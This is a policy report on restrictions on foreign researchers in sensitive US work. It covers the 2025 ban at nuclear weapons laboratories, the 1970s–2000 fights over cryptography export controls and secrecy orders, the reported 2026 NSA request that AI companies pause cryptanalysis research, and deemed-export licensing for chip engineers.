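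Foreign citizens have long done unclassified research at all the weapons laboratories. Until recently, the law required only a background review before citizens of countries on the Energy Department's sensitive list could enter the laboratories' non-public areas, according to CounselStack's *Safeguards and Security Matters*. In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress banned citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from those areas, starting on April 15, 2025.

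The ban covers the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories, nuclear weapons factories and naval reactor sites, if those parts directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration's work. PolicyRisk's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors* contains the text of the ban. The department may still admit US citizens, green card holders, international nuclear inspectors, and participants in nonproliferation or counterterrorism exchanges under a treaty or similar agreement. The ban has no exemption for refugees or people with asylum, so an Iranian who has just received asylum needs a waiver to work at Los Alamos, despite being a US person under export rules.

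To grant a waiver, the Secretary of Energy must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that admitting the person serves national security and that the person will see no classified or restricted data. The Secretary must also have consulted other agencies, and the background review must have found no undisclosed links to a foreign military or intelligence service.

A laboratory can reduce the ban's effect by dividing its site. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that an official explanation of the law allows this at places such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a laser used for both weapons work and basic science.

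Four laboratory directors gave figures on their foreign staff at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in February 2025, shortly before the ban began. Los Alamos had about 100 citizens of the four countries among roughly 18,000 people, or about 0.6 percent. Livermore had just under 60 Chinese citizens without green cards. At Argonne, a civilian laboratory near Chicago, about 700 of nearly 4,000 employees were foreign nationals, including a few hundred from China. Los Alamos and Livermore, both weapons laboratories, could therefore obey the ban without losing much of their workforce, while the same rule would remove a far larger share of Argonne's staff.

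### The laboratories' objections

While Congress was considering the ban, the Department of Energy warned that a proposal to cover all 17 laboratories would have "a significant impact" on them. The White House objected even to a narrower ban at the weapons laboratories, saying it would hamper talks with Chinese and Russian experts on stopping the spread of weapons and that existing screening was designed to catch dangerous visitors. Ambrose (2024) reported both objections in *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing DOE Labs*. Congress partly met the White House's concern with the exemption for nonproliferation exchanges.

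By the time of the House hearing, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore were preparing to comply with the ban. They defended their existing controls but did not argue against the ban itself. No foreign national at either laboratory could see classified research, and Livermore kept that research in separate buildings and on separate networks. All four directors reported no confirmed espionage by their current foreign staff. Thomas Mason of Los Alamos added that past spying there, going back to Fuchs, had generally involved classified information.

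At the Senate hearing about a week later, Senator Mike Lee gave a much more alarming account, saying that former laboratory researchers were helping China develop hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep into the earth, and submarines. Both accounts may be true. A scientist who learns unclassified techniques at an American laboratory, returns to China and uses them in weapons research has not necessarily committed espionage. Clearances can't prevent this, because learning unclassified techniques doesn't require one.

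Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, said at that hearing that open research could still be worth stealing because published papers leave out much of the data and practical knowledge behind a result, including what did not work. But she warned that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would only help China. She recommended clear rules for foreign researchers and faster approval for those who accept them.

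Richmond objected to restricting research that scientists intend to publish anyway. She cited figures that 88 percent of graduates who had been Chinese citizens were still in the United States after five years and 81 percent after ten. If laboratory staff stay at similar rates, a ban aimed at people who take their knowledge back to China would mostly exclude people who stay. The figures do not show what knowledge the others took with them, and even a small number of people could do serious damage.

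### The campaign to extend the ban

Paul Dabbar, who had overseen the laboratories in the first Trump administration, told the senators that the department should refuse citizens of hostile countries by default and make exceptions. He said that under the existing system, senior officials had delegated many approvals to the laboratories. Senator Tom Cotton added that a scientist whom one laboratory rejects can apply to another.

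Cotton's main statistic was that 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign scientists in the laboratories, or one in five, were Chinese or Russian. Ambrose gives the same totals for the 2023 fiscal year, but describes them as counts of people who had permission for access. Not all of these people were staff, and Ambrose notes that many presumably came to use the scientific instruments.

On January 13, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, Mike Lee and nine other Republicans asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all of his department's laboratory sites, information and technology. Their letter, published by Cotton's office in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), focused on the Genesis Mission, which President Trump started in November 2025 to use the laboratories for AI research. The senators wrote that the department had approved access for about 3,200 Chinese nationals without green cards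 in the 2024 fiscal year.

They gave three reasons why vetting these people was not enough. The department's counterintelligence office could not keep up with the number of people, China hides its researchers' links to the Communist Party, and the Chinese government can compel even a scientist with no such links to hand over what they know. Hiring more investigators could solve only the first problem. A clean record is weak evidence of how a person will act if officials later threaten a relative in China.

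Wright had not made the change by June, when Cotton and Lee wrote again. According to the department's figures for the 2025 fiscal year, published by Senator Mike Lee's office (2026), Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits, held about 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs, and used laboratory instruments more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. These figures can't be added to get a number of people, because one scientist may make several visits or use an instrument many times. The 2,100 employees would lose the most under a ban, and the letter doesn't include the number who have green cards.

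Cotton and Lee had introduced a bill to impose a wider ban, the GATE Act, in March 2025. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), a release from Lee's office. A House version appeared in August 2026, sponsored by Rep. Pat Harrigan, who had asked the four directors for their numbers the year before (Kredo, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026). The table compares current law, the House bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, 2026) and the senators' January request.

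| | Current law | House GATE Act | Senators' request, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens barred | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four and Cuba | China |
| Where | Weapons laboratories, weapons factories and naval reactor sites | All 17 national laboratories | All 17 national laboratories |
| Green card holders | Exempt | Exempt | Not specified |
| Refugees and people with asylum | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not specified |
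| Waiver | Secretary certifies to Congress 30 days before entry | Secretary consults the FBI and tells Congress within 30 days afterwards | None mentioned |

The House bill would take effect the day it became law and would cover people who already had access, so a Chinese researcher at Argonne without a green card would have to stop work that day unless the Secretary had issued a waiver. The laboratory would not have to wait 30 days after notifying Congress to use the waiver, as it must under the present one. The Secretary could also weigh the benefits of admitting someone against the risks, as Groves did in 1943.

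The exemption for green card holders does not fit the senators' main argument. Lee and Cotton wrote in June that China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen to help the intelligence services, wherever they live. That would include green card holders as well as visa holders, and both may have relatives in China. But Cotton told the 2025 hearing that he was not talking about permanent residents.

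## Cryptography research from the 1970s to December 2026

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research in cryptography, the study of secret codes and how to break them. In the United States, this was the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Then university researchers began to publish their own work. Nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created, under a legal category called Restricted Data, but Congress had never created an equivalent for cryptography. Officials who wanted to limit the new research therefore had to use laws on arms exports and patents, or ask researchers to limit it voluntarily.

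### The warning letter of 1977

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea into a practical system, now called RSA. Shamir was an Israeli citizen visiting MIT, so a rule barring foreign persons from the work would probably have excluded him.

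In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society organising a conference where Hellman's group planned to speak that October. He warned that talks and papers on cryptography could break ITAR, the weapons export rules, which required a licence to send technical data on the subject abroad or disclose it to foreigners. Journalists soon discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative.

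The society replied that authors and their employers were responsible for obeying the law. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but was less sure it could protect his students. Hellman therefore presented the papers that two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, had been due to present, while they stood beside him on the stage. At MIT, the RSA team had offered a copy of its paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and thousands of people sent one. The team held back the copies for several months while the university's lawyers examined the rules.

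All of this research was published despite the letter. The letter's main effects were a delay at MIT and that two students, who had less protection than their professor, stayed silent.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using ITAR to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment. The opinion did not become public until 1980, so for two years researchers worried that ITAR could be used against them.

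### Secrecy orders on private inventors

The government had more direct power over patent applicants. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security, even if the inventor has never worked for the government.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order that forbade him to describe the device to anyone who did not already know about it. Violating the order carried a penalty of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Under the order, Davida could hardly teach or supervise students in his own speciality. His university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's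 director, later called the order a bureaucratic mistake. Carl Nicolai, who had invented a voice scrambler with three friends in Seattle, also received a secrecy order in April 1978, which the government withdrew in October.

In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office issued an order to three Israelis: Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Shamir, who had returned to Israel. At the Weizmann Institute, they had developed a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identifies them. They had already described it at conferences in the United States, but the order told them to warn every American who knew of the work not to disclose it. The order treated the work as a secret to be kept from foreigners, although its inventors were foreigners themselves. The government withdrew it within weeks, after researchers objected.

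### Voluntary review and the secret at IBM

Inman preferred an agreement with researchers to more orders. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group in which the NSA took part. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The NSA could then explain its objections and ask for changes, but an author who disagreed could publish anyway. Davida, the group's only dissenter, argued that civilians needed open research to protect their own data.

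Many researchers sent in papers, and the agency asked for changes in only a few. The system was tolerable because it did not restrict who could do the research and left the decision to the author. For the same reason, it could not have stopped a researcher determined to publish a dangerous result.

Researchers worried more about funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic science, told Leonard Adleman that it would not pay for the cryptographic part of a project but that the NSA was willing to. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency might then classify his results. The foundation eventually agreed to fund the work.

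In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 its team had discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers and strengthened the design against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the discovery secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the same technique in 1990, and IBM researcher Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the company had already known of it.

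A few IBM employees and the government therefore kept their secret for about 16 years. Britain had less success with a discovery made in 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, worked out essentially the RSA system. GCHQ classified it, but the MIT team found it independently four years later. Everyone who knew of Cocks's discovery had a clearance, but that did not prevent outsiders from making it themselves.

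### Encryption software as a munition

By the 1990s ordinary companies needed encryption to protect payments and messages on the internet. The State Department still listed most encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a licence to export it. The NSA advised on these licences. Officials feared that if strong encryption spread abroad, the agency could no longer read the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals.

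From 1992 a company could fairly easily get approval to export weaker encryption software that used a 40-bit key. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave foreign customers one with 40-bit keys, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible keys.

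Besides the inconvenience of selling two versions, companies faced limits on who could write the software. ITAR had its own deemed-export rule, so a company needed a licence before a German engineer in California could work on the strong version. An American could also break the law by helping foreigners build a product with strong encryption abroad.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations at the end of 1996. Companies still needed export licences for most strong encryption. The new rules exempted printed books but not the same text in electronic form. In 1997 supporters of PGP, an American program for encrypting email, published its source code as a set of books, shipped them to Europe under this exemption and scanned the pages there. More than 70 volunteers spent over 1,000 hours correcting the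 scanned text before the program worked again.

### How development teams divided

US export controls were meant to keep American technology from foreigners. They apply to code of US origin wherever it goes, so even one American contribution could bring foreign software under them. Projects that wanted to distribute strong encryption worldwide therefore had to keep Americans out of part of the work.

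OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, is the clearest example. Theo de Raadt started it in 1995 in Calgary, Canada, where the law allowed the export of freely available encryption software as long as it didn't come from the United States. Developers in the United States could work on the rest of the system, but people elsewhere had to write the cryptographic parts. OpenBSD took its software for encrypting internet traffic from code that John Ioannidis had written in Athens. In June 1999 ten developers met in Calgary to work on encryption where US export rules would not restrict them. They called the event a hackathon, apparently the first use of the word.

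Debian, a version of Linux built by volunteers, kept its encryption software on a separate server outside the United States. Its developers had to maintain two collections and check which one each program belonged in. They began to merge the collections in 2002, two years after the US government relaxed its encryption export rules.

Companies also divided their work between countries. In 1997 Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, announced that it would sell encryption software written in Russia by Elvis+, a firm it owned 10 percent of. The Russian engineers had worked from specifications Sun had already published. The Commerce Department investigated whether Sun's engineers had given them unlicensed help. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, the company that sold the MIT system, opened an office in Brisbane built around two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had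 already written a widely used free encryption library. RSA maintained that US rules did not cover a product Australians had written without American help.

These arrangements moved skilled work and its revenue out of the United States and made it harder for American experts to find errors in the code that foreigners wrote. They also show that the controls did little to stop competent developers abroad. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Not all were strong or well made. The controls probably did slow the spread of encryption in ordinary software, because most people used whatever came with an American browser or operating system.

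### Why Peter Junger could not freely teach foreign students

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wrote a short encryption program to show his students how such software worked. Under ITAR, showing the program to a foreign student in class could be an unlicensed export, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Junger said he could not admit foreign students to the course while the rule stood, and in August 1996 he sued the government.

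ITAR did not cover general mathematical and scientific principles commonly taught at universities, so Junger could have explained to anyone how encryption works. He ran into difficulty when he wanted to show a program that encrypts. Principles and programs are hard to separate in computing, because the most precise way to explain an idea is often to write it in code. A lecturer who was unsure could apply for a licence, exclude foreign students or leave out the example.

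The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 were less strict about teaching. The department stated that teaching or discussing cryptography, even with foreign persons present, would not by itself amount to illegal assistance. Junger then concentrated on his right to put programs on his website, where people abroad could download them. In July 1997 officials told him that four of the five programs he had submitted needed a licence. They also said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one to send it electronically.

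### Bernstein and Junger v. Daley

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had brought a similar case earlier. As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech. She later found the licensing rules in ITAR unconstitutional, and then those in the EAR.

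In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed government permission before they could speak. Courts accept such systems only with strict safeguards, but the encryption rules let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive."

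In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to have a larger group of its judges rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case returned to Judge Patel. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. The appeals court left no binding ruling against the encryption controls, although people still often cite *Bernstein* as the case that defeated them.

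In 1998 a federal judge in Ohio ruled against Junger, deciding that encryption source code mainly performs a function, like a machine, and that the government could require a licence to export it. The Sixth Circuit reversed the decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming".

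The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new regulations, without deciding whether the export controls were constitutional. It said that a court must also consider what the code does, and that national security could justify some limits, but only if the government showed a real harm and a rule that would reduce it. *Junger* is therefore still good law on whether code is speech, but neither case settled how far the government may restrict it.

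Both men wanted to publish. An engineer who wants access to an employer's confidential code is in a different position, because the employer has chosen to keep the code secret and may decide who sees it. The rulings would help a foreign researcher at an AI company much more if the company wanted to publish the work and the government tried to stop it.

### The relaxation of 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department removed most restrictions on encryption exports. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online after telling the government where to find it. Companies could sell strong encryption products to most customers abroad after a single technical review, except in a few countries under embargo. The department also ended the licence requirement for foreign nationals who worked on encryption for US companies inside the United States.

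The lawsuits had put pressure on the government, and the software industry had lobbied for years with growing support in Congress. Foreign competition also made the old policy harder to defend. The agencies that had wanted the controls accepted the change, and American companies could again put their American and foreign employees on the same team.

### The request to stop AI research on codebreaking

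By 2026 AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in encryption that human experts had missed. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2 the government publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, new standards that rely on different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers.

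The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, the agency also wanted the companies to limit further work to a small, dedicated team that coordinated closely with the NSA.

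In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention a request from the NSA, a pause or a special team.

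The following day, Reuters reported on a third company and a set of draft rules. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. Google had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

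| Measure | What the NSA reportedly asked or proposed | What the companies said on December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on breaking encryption | Pause it | No mention of a pause |
| Staff who continue the work | A small team that coordinates with the NSA | Access to the findings is restricted; no mention of who has it |
| Security clearances | Proposed for sensitive cryptography work | No mention |
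| New findings | Proposed that the NSA see significant ones first | They reported these weaknesses promptly and consulted on disclosure |
| Customers' use of models | Proposed limits on finding weaknesses | They are adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography |

On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The evidence for the request therefore comes from anonymous sources, though several news organisations found sources who gave similar accounts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when", but he did not say that it had asked his company to stop.

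Anthropic published papers on cryptography on November 30, by which time it had reportedly been waiting for more than a month. The papers concerned a different kind of mathematics from the weaknesses it had reported privately, and may have described work it had finished before the pause.

### Whether clearance or citizenship was a condition

None of these reports describes clearance or citizenship as a condition of the pause. The New York Times account, as Faisal summarises it, concerns the size of the team and its contact with the NSA. A company could meet that request with a team including a Canadian on a work visa, unless the NSA refused to share information with that person.

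The clearance requirement is part of the draft rules, which the NSA had shared with the companies. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that Reuters could not tell whether the rules would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. No report mentions a separate citizenship rule, but a clearance rule would have nearly the same effect and would also exclude green card holders.

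Clearances are only for government work, so the NSA would have to give the companies contracts or create some other way for their employees to get clearances. Even American cryptographers would have to wait for their background investigations to finish. But a clearance rule could apply to the research itself, so the government would not need to show that an employee who uses a model receives an export.

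Geo News reports that, according to one of the Reuters sources, some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to see it. The three Israeli inventors briefly faced something similar in 1987, but they worked at an institute outside American control. An employee of an American company would lose access to files, models and colleagues. The companies employ foreign experts around the world and would have to seek exemptions or give the work to American staff.

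### Arguments over the pause

One argument for restricting the research is that it could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Stopping the research would leave less to steal, and confining it to a small team would limit how many people could leak it. Banks, hospitals and governments also need time to replace vulnerable encryption, and an attacker who learned of a weakness first could read their messages in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027.

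*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) made the most prominent objection. It is by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but distinguishes these from slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop trying, adversaries may find the weaknesses first, and mathematical discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without such an interest hold the same view.

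The companies cited this argument in their joint statement, which suggests they were not entirely happy with the restrictions. Castro (2026), of the think tank ITIF, also warned in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed. In July, before anyone reported a pause, the cryptographer Matthew Green had argued that AI was getting good at this work at an ideal time, because the world was already replacing its old encryption and researchers could test the new standards before everyone depended on them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

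Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks governments can regulate mathematics and, in practice, largely prevent this kind of work. But Mowshowitz expects a halt at the three leading companies to gain only a few months to a year or two. General progress in AI makes codebreaking easier even if nobody works on it directly, so weaknesses could accumulate unnoticed until someone looks for them.

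Goldwasser and the officials disagree mainly about who is likely to find the next weakness. A pause protects defenders if a foreign laboratory would need to steal the American work to find it, but mostly deprives them of a warning if the laboratory can find it unaided within months. A small team with security clearances could keep looking and tell defenders what it found. This would meet part of Goldwasser's concern, but it would lose the foreign cryptographers and outside scrutiny that Goldwasser's argument depends on.

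### From 1996 to 2026

In 1996 the government was trying to control knowledge that was already in textbooks. Professors, students and foreign companies could all write strong encryption, and officials could at best slow its spread by controlling American software. The 2026 findings are unpublished, and producing them required unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. The NSA could reach most of the people in the United States who can do this work by making three requests, which would never have been possible with the cryptographers of the 1990s. A limit on staff is therefore likely to work better now, at least inside the country.

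The export controls also had a different aim, which was to stop foreigners from getting strong encryption. The 2026 request concerns ways of breaking encryption that Americans use, so the public has more to lose from a leak than it did when PGP reached Europe.

Foreign researchers may need less time to catch up than they once did. IBM's secret lasted 16 years and GCHQ's lasted four, when rediscovery depended on a few gifted people choosing the same problem. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter expects China's openly available models to make the same discoveries after six to nine months, while Mowshowitz, who quotes him, puts the delay closer to 12 months. Counting from October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly stopped, Chinese models would catch up in January 2027 on the first estimate, between April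 and July on the second, and around October on the third. The January date would come before Anthropic and OpenAI had finished protecting their own systems. These are guesses about AI ability in general, though, and no one has published a comparison of how well American and Chinese models break codes.

The 1996 limits were law, with published rules and criminal penalties, and applied to both a law professor in Ohio and Netscape. The reported pause is a request, so companies can agree to it or end it within days, and the agency can adjust it without rewriting a regulation. But companies may not feel free to refuse after the Commerce Department showed in June that it could restrict a company's models with a single letter.

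A private request is also harder to challenge in court than a published rule. Junger could sue because officials had told him in writing which of his programs needed a licence. If Anthropic moves a foreign cryptographer to other work because of a private conversation with the NSA, the cryptographer has no published rule to challenge and may never learn what the agency asked for.

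## Chip and space companies: staff licences and discrimination claims

In 2000 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for foreign nationals who worked on encryption at US companies. Chip companies got no such exemption, so they still apply for licences one engineer at a time. Space companies come under ITAR, the stricter rules for weapons, and many avoid applying by hiring only US persons. Some employers have also turned away people who need no licence, which federal law forbids.

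### A licence for one engineer

A US chip company that wants to hire a Chinese citizen to design processors using technology on the Commerce Control List must consider export law before the engineer arrives. When it sponsors anyone for an H-1B visa, it must tell the immigration authorities whether the job needs an export licence, according to Mondaq's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications*.

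The company then applies online to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), BIS sends back any application that names more than one person. The company uploads the engineer's passport, visa, work authorisation and résumé, along with its technology control plan and a letter of explanation.

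In the letter, the company must describe which technology the engineer will see, where, and in what form. It must also explain the engineer's duties and what it expects to gain from them, such as a better product or a new manufacturing process. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not a good enough description. The form has a field for a dollar value, where the company can enter $1.

The résumé must include much more than an employer would normally ask for. It must give the engineer's place of birth, degrees, jobs, publications and military service, including compulsory service, and explain any gaps. It must also list every citizenship and permanent residency, although only the most recent one determines whether the company needs a licence.

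A licensing officer checks the technology's classification, its intended use and the person who will receive it, and a senior officer reviews the result, according to *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. Officials may also consult the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days for its first review, and the other departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by the think tank CSIS. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. Disagreements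 are rare. In the 2023 fiscal year, the first committee reviewed 614 cases and the second 45, out of nearly 38,000 applications of all kinds, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. The engineer must promise in writing not to pass the technology on without permission. Once a year, the company reports whether the engineer's job or immigration status has changed. If the engineer has left, the company also reports where they went, if it knows. The licence is valid only while the engineer's visa and work authorisation are valid, and the engineer no longer needs it after getting a green card.

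Officials can also limit what the engineer sees. An older version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* lists standard licence conditions for chip designers. These conditions limited designers to technology no more advanced than the 65-nanometre generation of chips and barred them from technology for making lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. An AI developer could ask for a similar licence that let a researcher query a model but not copy its weights.

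While the application is pending, the engineer may join the company, be paid and work on anything that doesn't involve the controlled technology. The company must enforce this restriction itself. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, paid $115,000 to settle charges that included letting a Russian employee see controlled technology after it knew that the employee needed a licence.

### How many people need one, and how long they wait

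The headline figures in the annual reports of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combine every kind of export licence. Its *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022* gives separate worldwide totals for deemed exports, including those in other countries. Companies made 969 applications in 2018, 1,308 in 2019, 1,207 in 2020, 924 in 2021 and 1,457 in 2022. The 2022 total was less than 4 percent of all licence applications, and far smaller than the several hundred thousand people who work in the United States on H-1B visas. Most foreign staff never need a licence, because they don't handle controlled technology or because the rules don't require one for their country.

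Many of those who need a licence are Chinese. In 2020 BIS denied only three of 482 licence applications for releases to Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). Those 482 were about 40 percent of the year's worldwide total. Only six of the 2022 applications were for Taiwanese nationals, and BIS approved them all.

The approval rate was just as high two decades earlier. The GAO reported in 2002 that the Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed-export applications in the 2001 fiscal year and rejected three. Most approvals were for nationals of countries that the government worried about, who would work on computers, electronics or telecommunications. These figures suggest that employers have historically lost more to delay than to refusals. However, they may make the system look more lenient than it is, because a company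 that expects a refusal may not apply, or may hire somebody else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process a licence application of any kind in fiscal year 2023. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives averages of 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications, a fifth fewer than in 2023. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares 2025 with 2023 and links the delays to the loss of roughly 20 percent of the Commerce Department's staff under the Trump administration. However, most of the increase had occurred by fiscal year 2024, before President Trump returned to office.

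Applications involving China averaged about 90 days in 2022, compared with 43 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. Industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* show that even applications to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan averaged 76 days in the first half of 2025.

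Chip companies describe much longer waits than the official average. CSIS surveyed 31 technology exporters in early 2026, two thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Respondents complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. The sample is small, and frustrated companies were more likely to answer. The official average may leave out some of the longest waits, since an application that officials hold indefinitely would not count as processed.

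Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed companies for the US-China Business Council, which represents American firms that trade with China. Seven of the 20 that answered the question complained of delays in getting deemed-export licences. Companies also described licence rejections they thought unjustified, trouble recruiting foreign nationals and having fewer people to put on research projects. If the engineer in Oregon has to wait six months for a licence, the company may have to give the design work to someone else or postpone it.

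### The October 2022 rule on Americans in Chinese chip factories

A deemed-export rule restricts foreign persons' access to American technology. On October 7, 2022, BIS also restricted what Americans could do for Chinese chip factories. US persons needed a licence to ship, service or otherwise support equipment and materials for a factory in China that made advanced chips. The rule covered processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, and memory chips above similar thresholds.

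Ordinary export controls apply to goods, software and technology with some link to the United States. This rule applied to people, so it covered an American engineer who repaired a machine with no American parts. The rule also used the wider definition of "US person", which includes everyone physically in the United States. An American or a green card holder had to stop work at an advanced factory in Wuhan, and a Chinese citizen on a visa could not support the factory remotely from California.

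BIS used the same kind of power as in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but it informed all US persons by publishing the rule, so anyone could read which factories and activities it covered.

The limit on US persons took effect on October 12, five days after the announcement. That day ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving any customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered. KLA, a Californian maker of inspection equipment, stopped supplying advanced Chinese factories. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and another American equipment maker, Lam Research, were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory chip maker. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop development work.

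The companies removed people before studying the details, as Anthropic did with its customers in 2026. The rule was hardest on Americans employed by Chinese companies, who could not simply move to another project. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They could leave, seek a licence they were unlikely to get, change their duties or give up US citizenship. Gerald Yin, founder of the toolmaker AMEC, later became a Chinese citizen again, according to press reports in 2025.

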